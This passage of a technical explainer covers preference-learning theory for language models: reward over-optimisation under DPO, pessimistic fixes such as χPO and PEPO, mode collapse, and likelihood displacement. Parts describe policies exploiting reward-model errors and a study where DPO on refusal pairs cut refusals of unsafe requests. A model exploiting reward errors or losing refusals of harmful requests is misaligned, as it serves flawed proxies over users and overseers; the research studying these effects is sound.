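This assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the comparisons. C is 1 if the policy equals the reference model, and 100 if the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time.

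A reward model's average error can grow by a factor of up to √C when the policy moves away from the reference model. Suppose the reward model overestimates the reward of one answer by 1 and is exactly right about all others, and the reference model gives that answer once in a hundred times. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then 0.1 on the reference model's answers. For a policy that always gives the overrated answer, the error is 1, which is larger by a factor of √C = 10, while the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 4.6 nats. If the reference model gave the answer once in a million times, √C would be 1,000, but the KL divergence would still be only 13.8 nats. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that KL is too weak a penalty, because it can grow much more slowly than the reward model's error.

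### Pessimism as a remedy

Collecting more comparisons of the policy's current answers would fill the gaps in the data, but it takes money and time. The alternative is pessimism, which means treating an answer as no better than the data can support. Three methods build pessimism into DPO.

DPO scores an answer by β ln ρ, where ρ is the ratio π/π_ref. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of the loss to use β(ρ + ln ρ) instead. This corresponds to adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which rises with C itself, to the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone can make an answer up to about 22,000 times more likely than the reference model does. Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times.

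They illustrate the difference with four answers. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05. Two of the answers are so rare that there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. In that case, the data cannot show which of the two is good, and the learner may guess wrong.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
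| Common and decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4% | 99% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

DPO and χPO start from the same wrong rewards, but DPO's average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02, while χPO's rises to 0.50. A larger β would protect DPO from these errors, but it would also keep the policy close to the mediocre reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version of the example, no β balances these two effects well for DPO.

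Their general guarantee is that χPO learns a policy nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is calculated for the policy one wants to match. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The χPO proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a model able to represent the ideal policy, bounded rewards, and a β chosen with knowledge of C. It also assumes that the reference model wrote the compared answers, which is not true of the Olmo 3 developers' pairs because two Qwen3 models wrote them. The χPO bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and is about 3,000 for a range of 4, so the bound is a better guide to trends than to how many comparisons a developer needs.

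Liu and colleagues instead add an SFT loss to DPO, usually on the chosen answers. In their three-answer example, the SFT term rewards putting probability on answer a, so the best policy always gives a. They point out that β only scales DPO's update for each pair, whereas the SFT term also changes its direction. The method has a similar guarantee if the data cover both the target policy and the distribution of answers that the SFT term imitates. The proof also requires the set of possible reward models to be roughly convex, meaning that for any two models, the set contains another that does at least as well as a weighted average of the two. Huang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for language models and prove that the guarantee can fail without it.

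*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement to know which model wrote the answers. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. Apart from a correction for each prompt, an answer's final weight is the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. If two policies give one answer probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and another answer 0.60 and 0.02, the first answer gets the higher weight because neither policy gives it a very low probability.

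PEPO's guarantee, however, covers only the tabular case, in which the learner treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a finite table. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Since there are more than 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, the bound is not useful for a real language model. Barla and colleagues leave open whether one method can handle both general models and answers of unknown origin.

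The PEPO experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from many models, including GPT-4. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once it had enough policies. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama 8B model, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO plus SFT. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Because these figures come from each method's best epoch, they don't measure how well the policies withstood further training. PEPO also generates answers more slowly than DPO and does not produce a single set of weights that a later training stage could start from.

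### Falling quality without falling variety

Over-optimisation concerns the quality of a model's answers, whereas distributional collapse concerns how widely the model spreads probability across them. To separate the two, we can change the example of Liu and colleagues slightly, so that c stands for a hundred equally bad answers that share c's probability.

| Policy | Average true reward | Entropy (nats) |
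|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.675 | 1.41 |
| Half on a, half spread over the bad answers | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| Always a | 1 | 0 |

The second policy minimises the DPO loss but has become worse and more varied, so it has over-optimised without collapsing. The third has lost all its variety but gives the best answer every time. A real policy can also over-optimise and collapse at once, by settling on a few bad answers that score well.

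## Why the training objective favours near-certainty

Over-optimisation starts from a reward that is wrong somewhere. But a policy can also concentrate on one answer when the reward is exactly right, because the optimum of the RLHF objective already gives most of the probability to whatever the majority prefers. Slocum and colleagues derive how strong this effect is. Their result describes a real and harmful loss of variety only if four premises hold:

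1. The raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learned reward reproduces the share of raters behind each answer.
2. β is well below 1.
3. Training gets close to the optimum.
4. The minority's choices reflect more than mistakes.

### From a majority to near-certainty

Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer y to answer y′. A reward model that fits them exactly has σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = p, so the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Inserting this gap into the RLHF optimum gives

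π(y) / π(y′) = π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

In other words, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means raising the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the policy gives the preferred answer these probabilities:

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
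|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, an answer that 61% of raters prefer gets a probability of 99%. At β = 0.01, a majority of just over 51% is enough to reach the same probability. With more than two answers, p becomes the share of raters who like an answer best, provided that one set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits all the preferences. Raising the shares in the inequality survey to the tenth power therefore corresponds to tuning at β = 0.1.

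Slocum and colleagues argue that the same effect narrows word choice, because the policy will nearly always pick one of two synonyms even if raters hardly care which. Whether it does depends on β. A 51% preference becomes only 60% at β = 0.1, and if raters split evenly, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two words at any β.

### When every label agrees

If all raters prefer y to y′, then p = 1 and the reward gap is infinite. The optimum gives y′ zero probability whatever the value of β, so even a strong KL penalty does not prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples make unanimity more common. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, the observed share preferring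 y is always 0% or 100%.

In one simulation, a policy over three answers, a, b and c, was trained on one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every β tested. The policy had a separate parameter for each answer, so nothing it learned about one answer affected the others. A language model, however, shares its weights across all pairs, and conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the gaps in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers finite.

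RLHF has some protection because its reward models usually underfit such data, which keeps the reward gaps finite. Even so, when β is 0.1, a reward gap of 3, which corresponds to a 95% majority, makes the optimum favour the better answer by about 10¹³ to 1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to remove the infinite gap. It replaces the log-odds with the answer's average win rate against sampled answers, which cannot exceed 1. For two answers that are equally likely and sampled equally often, the optimum gives the preferred one a probability of σ((p − 0.5)/β). At β = 0.1, a 60% majority becomes 73% instead of 98%, and unanimity becomes 99.3% instead of 100%. Raising β to 1 lowers the unanimous case to 62%, but would change nothing in DPO. IPO therefore lets β limit concentration even when preferences are unanimous, though a small β still produces a concentrated policy.

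### What the reference model contributes

Xiao and colleagues attribute preference collapse to the reference model rather than to a small β. Even with β = 1 and a perfect reward model, the optimal policy's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If raters prefer an answer 70 to 30 and the reference model favours it 90 to 10, the policy gives that answer 95% of the time. If the reference model instead favours the other answer 90 to 10, the policy gives the raters' preferred answer only 21% of the time. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not change the optimum, and replacing KL with another divergence from the same family still leaves the policy biased by the reference model's imbalance.

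Xiao and colleagues generated two answers per prompt and compared their probabilities under two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One answer usually had nearly all of their combined probability, although the reward models' preferences were much more even. Differences in length probably explain this. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer is about 70,000 times more likely than a 150-token one. However, this compares exact strings, and a longer answer usually has more possible rewordings. If the 150-token answer had 70,000 equally likely rewordings, together they would be about as likely as the shorter answer. A large gap in probability between two strings is therefore weak evidence that a policy neglects a point of view.

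GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the case in which several answers are equally good. The log of the optimum's probability ratio is

ln(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero, so β does not affect their relative probability. Suppose a reference model assigns 45% probability to a correct answer A, 5% to another correct answer B, and 50% to a wrong answer. As β falls, the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero, but A stays nine times as likely as B, so the policy approaches 90% A and 10% B. The objective neither worsens nor corrects the imbalance between the correct answers.

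When rewards are unequal, β determines which answer is more likely. In one example, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The common answer is more likely above this value, and the higher-reward answer is more likely below it. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward answer is about 10 billion times as likely as the common one.

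A frequent suggestion is to reverse the KL penalty, so that it averages ln(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. According to the usual intuition, the standard direction makes a model settle on one peak of a distribution, and the reversed direction makes it cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target in either direction, so what matters is the target itself. For the reversed penalty it is

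π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep the reference model's ratio.

The two directions differ more when rewards are unequal. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.001, the standard penalty gives the lower-reward answer a probability below 10⁻⁴³, while the reversed penalty gives it 0.5%. Both targets have essentially one peak, but a few hundred samples from the reversed-penalty target would probably include the lower-reward answer.

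### Does training reach the optimum?

Developers stop training long before they can be sure they have reached an optimum, but small changes to individual tokens can be enough to make a model nearly certain about whole answers. For an 80% majority and β = 0.1, DPO has to change the log-ratio of the two answers by 13.9 nats, which is only 0.07 nats per token over a 200-token answer.

Training can also make a policy more concentrated than the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was more likely from the start. The optimal policy keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s at every β, so the runs that settled on 1 and those that settled on 2 cannot all have reached it.

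Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. When a policy learns from its own samples, it writes common answers more often, so they receive more updates. For a simple softmax policy that follows the gradient of the average reward,

rate of change of ln(π(A) / π(B)) = π(A) × a(A) − π(B) × a(B)

where a is the advantage, an answer's reward minus the policy's current average. In the example with two correct answers, the average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But A's term is 0.225 and B's is 0.025, so A pulls ahead. If one follows the equations until the wrong answer is down to 1%, A has 97.8% and B has 1.2%. The ratio has grown from 9 to 80, and B has become less likely although it is correct.

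Sinha and colleagues write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. But a KL penalty adds its own term to the update, and the combined objective has only one optimum, at which the ratio is still 9. When β is small, the pull back towards that ratio is weak, so training may end before it has much effect. Ordinary DPO avoids this particular feedback because it learns from a fixed set of answers.

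Their remedy is to divide each reward by the share of sampled answers that reached the same outcome, so that rare correct answers count for more. On a small grid problem with four equally good regions, this reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a final number but hard for an essay.

### Disagreement as noise or opinion

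When raters disagree because of independent mistakes, sharpening at β = 0.1 acts much like a majority vote among 101 of them. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time, as does the policy in the table. At 51%, the majority chooses it 58% of the time and the policy 60%. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such noise may explain why their policies got worse as they approached the raters' own split. But a majority vote does not correct mistakes that most raters share. If 60% prefer an answer only because it is longer, the sharpened policy still chooses it about 98% of the time.

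If 60% of raters prefer one response, the reward gap is the same whether the other 40% misread the question or hold a different view. Developers usually set one β for all prompts, so training treats both cases alike. Xiao and colleagues want policies to match the raters' split only on prompts without a single correct answer, which requires someone to identify those prompts.

Even when only one answer is correct, the less preferred approach can be worth keeping. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A policy that keeps this split has a 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. After sharpening at β = 0.1, the chance falls to 16%.

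### Which pairs the raters see

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one set of rewards fits every pair, so DPO's ideal solution does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Otherwise, no set of rewards fits every pair, and frequent pairs influence the solution more. IPO's solution depends on which answers are sampled even under Bradley-Terry, because IPO scores an answer by its win rate against the sampled answers.

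For example, suppose raters prefer A to B by 70% to 30%, and both almost always beat a poor answer C (A 99.1% of the time and B 98%). The reference model finds A and B equally likely, and β is 0.1. If 98% of the sampled answers are C, A and B have nearly the same win rate, and IPO gives A 54% of their combined probability. If the samples are half A and half B, the gap in win rates widens and A gets 88%, even though the raters' preferences are the same. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when there are a few good answers and a long tail of bad ones, sampling better answers more often makes IPO separate the good ones more sharply.

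In online training, raters compare answers sampled from the current policy, and as the policy improves, it samples more of the answers it already favours. If developers also replace the reference model with the latest policy after every round, the exponents (1/β) from each round add up. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ten rounds of RLHF at β = 1 multiply the starting model's odds of giving one answer over another by the raters' odds to the tenth power, the same as one round at β = 0.1. A β that looks safe for one round may not be safe for a long series.

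Chen and colleagues prove that the entropy of an IPO-trained policy falls towards zero under such a schedule if preferences form a consistent ranking and the majority favouring the higher-ranked of two answers does not shrink as the answers get further apart in the ranking. Mixing the latest policy with a fixed reference model prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close to collapsing if the fixed model has little weight. If preferences are circular, the policy may instead keep oscillating between answers.

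They checked these results by simulation. They built 4,924 consistent sets of preferences over four answers from human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, and ran 3,000 rounds on each. Entropy dropped to nearly zero as they made the updates stronger or gave the latest policy more weight in the reference. They didn't train a language model in these experiments, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how many rounds a real model would take.

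### Separating spread from closeness

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π_ref over the policy's answers, which is high when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A single β therefore controls both how much the objective rewards entropy and how close it keeps the policy to the reference model.

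Xiao and colleagues drop the cross-entropy and give the entropy a weight of 1. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the raters' split exactly, and they prove that essentially no other penalty does so. But their OPT model wrote gibberish, with a perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. With OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, almost all meaningless. One sensible answer would need a reward 108 higher than theirs to be as likely as all of them together.

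Restoring the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability brought Llama-2-7B, at β = 1, closer to the reward model's preferences between pairs of answers, with a divergence of 1.57 instead of 2.23. But the text did not become more varied. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps both terms but gives the entropy its own weight, α:

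average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α), and setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With β at 0.1 and an even reference model, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 turns a 60% majority into 88% instead of 98%, and α = 1 restores 60%. It also weakens the reference model's imbalance: odds of 9 to 1 count as only 1.25 to 1 when α is 1. Raising β to 1 instead would restore the raters' odds but multiply them by the full 9. The method needs only a small change to DPO, whose margin becomes

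α × ln(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) − β × ln(π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected))

Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model this way and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. The method gave a better trade-off between the two than sampling from a DPO model at higher temperatures in all nine pairings, and it also beat the other sampling techniques they tried in six. Quality still fell when α was large, and their best results came from values between β and 1.

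On mathematics, DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where its most common approach usually works. Soft Preference Learning did better on the hard part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 128 attempts per model, it solved 10% more problems than DPO, and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's calibration worse than it was after SFT, while a moderately higher α made it better, at similar accuracy.

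GX-Chen and colleagues leave the KL penalty alone and change the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β × ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

At the optimum, the added term cancels the reference model's preference for z, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. In the example with two correct answers and β at 0.1, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, which makes it as likely as A. The cancellation also removes the KL penalty's protection among these answers, so if the reward model wrongly gives a strange answer a high score, MARA makes it as likely as a good one.

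When asked to write 1 or 2, models in many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often. The results for open-ended chat are less clear. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the better of two MARA versions produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.01 before training and 3.96 with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method (standard errors were about 0.25). This version also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training (1.60 against 1.32). But on a measure based on meaning, its answers were no more varied than GRPO's, and both were less varied than the untuned model's.

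## How training lowers the probability of preferred answers

The optimum of the DPO objective describes the result of perfect training. Actual training takes many small steps, which can make the preferred answers less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for this in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and measure it by the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

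### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let g(y) be the gradient of ln π(y|x), the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises that answer's log-probability fastest. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β × σ(−margin) × (g(chosen) − g(rejected))

Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. If η is the learning rate and k stands for η × β × σ(−margin), the log-probabilities change by approximately

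chosen: k × (|g(chosen)|² − g(chosen)·g(rejected))

rejected: k × (g(chosen)·g(rejected) − |g(rejected)|²)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives k × |g(chosen) − g(rejected)|², which is never negative, so a small step on a pair never shrinks its margin. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever g(chosen)·g(rejected) is larger than |g(chosen)|². Suppose g(chosen) has length 1, g(rejected) has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Their inner product is then 1.2, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.2k and the rejected answer's by −2.8k.

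Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the same condition and tracked both expressions in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, as its expression turned from positive to negative. The chosen answer's log-probability always changes at least as favourably as the rejected one's. The paper makes this claim about probabilities, for which it does not hold in general. If the chosen answer in the example has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the chosen answer's probability falls by about 0.1k and the rejected one's by only 0.003k.

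Gradients point in similar directions when two answers use the same words in similar contexts. For example, if the preferred answer is "Paris, a city on the Seine" and the rejected answer is "Lyon, a city on the Seine", training raises the probability of "a city on the Seine" after "Paris" and lowers it after "Lyon". The model computes both probabilities with the same weights and from similar hidden states, so each change counteracts the other.

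### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one-token answers and a single training prompt. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

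| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes, a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, other variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

DPO can lower the probability of a preferred answer because of the vectors that the output layer assigns to tokens. Each step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction, including tokens that were not part of the comparison.

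A two-dimensional example shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Suppose the token vectors are (−1, 1) for No, (−2, 1) for Never and (2, 0) for Yes. No minus Never is (1, 0), which points towards Yes because Never is further from Yes than No is. Moving the hidden state by (1, 0) changes the logits by −1 for No, −2 for Never and +2 for Yes. Starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.45, 0.02 and 0.53. No has gained on Never, which lowers the loss, but Yes is now the most likely answer. This example keeps the token vectors fixed. Training also changes them, which helps the chosen token, so the outcome in a real model depends on which effect is larger.

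### A score for similar pairs

For answers of several tokens, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of an answer and call the difference below the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. With H for the sum,

CHES = H(chosen)·H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|²

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation assumes that training can change every hidden state freely. It also replaces each of a set of coefficients with 1. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models tested.

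To test the score, they ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by it and trained models with DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the last hidden states predicted the falls.

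CHES depends partly on the lengths of the two answers. If every hidden state were the same vector h, a chosen answer of n tokens and a rejected one of m tokens would score n × (m − n) × |h|², which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real hidden states differ, but for Llama-3-8B more than 99% of the inner products between the two answers' hidden states were positive. Razin and colleagues therefore also use a version that averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

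### Training to refuse, and refusing less

They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were the same type, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals.

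DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training had no competing aim, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the rates about as much as training on all the pairs. Both kinds of pair tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

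### Squeezing

Similarity between the answers can cause displacement. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another cause, the squeezing effect, which the softmax produces when training lowers an answer's probability.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the log-probability of the last one by adjusting the logits directly. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the rejected token's logit by one minus its probability, which is 0.99, and raises every other logit by that token's own probability, which is 0.60, 0.30 or 0.09. The most likely token therefore gets the largest increase. The first row below the starting point shows the result, and the other rows show the same step when the second or the first token is rejected instead.

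| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| Step against the fourth | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Step against the second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Step against the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

When a training step rejects the fourth token, the first token's probability rises by 0.083, but only 0.008 of that comes from the fourth. The rest comes from the second and third tokens, which training did not target. Lowering an unlikely token's probability frees almost none for the others, so the step's main effect comes from boosting the other tokens unequally. Lowering a likely token's probability frees enough for the others to share, as in the last row.

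For very small steps, another token gains only if its probability exceeds

(sum of all squared probabilities) − (probability of the rejected token)

The sum is 0.458 here, so the threshold for a step against the fourth token is 0.448, and only the first token has a probability above it. For a step against the first token, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains probability. Ren and Sutherland report that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the rejected answer is unlikely. The formula explains both trends, because concentration raises the first term and an unlikely rejected answer lowers the second.

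Repeating the step against the fourth token five times raises the first token's probability to 97%. The model has become more confident in the first token even though no comparison has involved it and nothing in the data suggests that it is better than the second.

The DPO loss does little to stop this early. With β at 0.1, the weight on each pair's gradient, σ(−margin), falls only from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time training has multiplied the probability ratio of the chosen answer to the rejected one by almost 500 million (20 nats). *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text as input, attributes squeezing to the remaining gradient from "easy negatives", rejected answers for which the loss is already small.

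The four-token example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen answer. At the first position where the two answers differ, they share the same context, so the upward and downward pushes have opposite effects on the other tokens' logits and cancel out. If the second token is chosen and the fourth rejected, a step of size 1 raises the second token's probability from 0.30 to 0.54. In this simple model, squeezing can therefore lower the chosen answer's probability only through later positions, where the contexts differ. There, the rejected answer's contexts receive only the downward push, and the effects of that push spread to the chosen answer's contexts through shared weights. Ren and Sutherland likewise say that squeezing is more complicated in practice.

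They tracked a range of answers similar to the chosen and rejected ones and found that none became more probable during DPO. The probability moved instead to the output that the model already rated most likely. They suggest that this squeezing effect can lead to repeated phrases. The effect does not explain why some policies end up repeating a token that was rare before training, since it favours whatever was most probable.

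### Draining the chosen answer

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers in a "bag-of-words" model. Such a model gives each word a fixed score regardless of context, so the probability of an answer depends only on which words it contains and how often.

Suppose a model ignores context and has a vocabulary of five words with equal starting scores. The chosen answer is "a good red car" and the rejected answer is "a good red bus". The shared words cancel in the gradient, so training changes only two scores, raising "car" to some value w and lowering "bus" to −w. Since the model ignores context, the higher score makes "car" more likely at every position.

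| w | Margin at β = 0.1 | "a good red car" | "car car car car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.0005% | 81% |

The probability of the chosen answer rises slightly at first and then falls almost to zero. By DPO's measure, this fall happens early in training, when the margin between the chosen and rejected answers is 0.8, which corresponds to only a 69% chance that the chosen answer is preferred.

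For answers of equal length, the proof shows that an upper bound on the chosen answer's probability, exp(−3w) in the example, falls with every step. The probability itself can still rise for a while below this bound, as it does here. Fisch and colleagues also show that probability moves to strings made up only of the word that most distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. A real language model conditions each word on the ones before it, so it can learn to write "car" only once. The result therefore shows what the loss permits when a model generalises crudely, but it doesn't establish what a transformer will do.

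### The 3D-properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) groups several of these observations under three names. In the "drastic drop", the rejected answer's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's. In "degradation", training stops raising the chosen answer's probability and only lowers the rejected one's. In "dispersion", both lose probability to answers that are not in the preference data.

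Their argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The derivative for the rejected answer is π(chosen)/π(rejected) times as large as the derivative for the chosen answer, so it is 100 times as large when the chosen answer is 100 times as likely. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit and the chosen answer's derivative approaches zero.

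This contrast depends on the choice of unit. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities always have the same size, β × σ(−margin), and shrink together. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the token-level gradients are similar in scale. The imbalance therefore can't explain displacement by itself. The chosen answer's probability falls only if the two answers share tokens or weights, which Yan and colleagues also assume.

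In their toy experiment, a small network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts, and two of the answers never appeared in the comparisons. During DPO, the chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen answers gained. The chosen answers lost less probability when they and the rejected answers both started with a high probability, as they would if the policy had written them.

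### Raising the chosen answer directly

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT term −γ ln π(chosen), which is also used against over-optimisation. It adds η × γ × |g(chosen)|² to the change in the chosen answer's log-probability. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, if β is 0.1, a γ above 0.01 prevents the fall at the start of training. Unlike the DPO update, the term does not fade as the margin grows.

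In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering the data did. The term also brings back some weaknesses of pure imitation, which lowered benchmark scores when the Olmo 3 developers tried it.

DPO-Positive, which Razin and colleagues list among the variants of DPO, acts only when needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

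β × λ × max(0, ln π_ref(chosen) − ln π(chosen))

In the earlier example, where the chosen answer lost 8 nats and the rejected one 15, a λ of 5 changes the margin from 0.7 to −3.3 and raises the loss from 0.403 to 3.34. The loss now penalises the policy for lowering the chosen answer's probability, even though the rejected answer's probability fell further. While the penalty is active, the chosen answer's gradient is weighted 1 + λ times as heavily as the rejected one's. The penalty applies only to the exact chosen string, however, and does not control which other answers gain or lose probability.

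Yan and colleagues instead weaken the push against the rejected answer by giving it a smaller β. On 2,000 mathematics problems, lowering this β from 0.1 to 0.08 raised a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model's share of fully correct solutions from 29.9% to 30.1%, a difference of about four problems. In a poem-writing test, quality also improved as β fell to about 0.08, then declined at lower values.

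Fisch and colleagues replace the preference labels with scores from a separate reward model and train the policy to reproduce the difference between the two answers' scores. This gives the policy's margin a finite target, so it does not grow without limit. Combining several reward models gave a win rate of 65.8% against the SFT model on a dialogue dataset, compared with 64.2% for DPO. The gains were larger when the researchers deliberately biased the training data towards short summaries. But this loss also depends only on differences, so for a single pair it does not stop the probabilities of both answers from falling together.

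### Choosing better pairs

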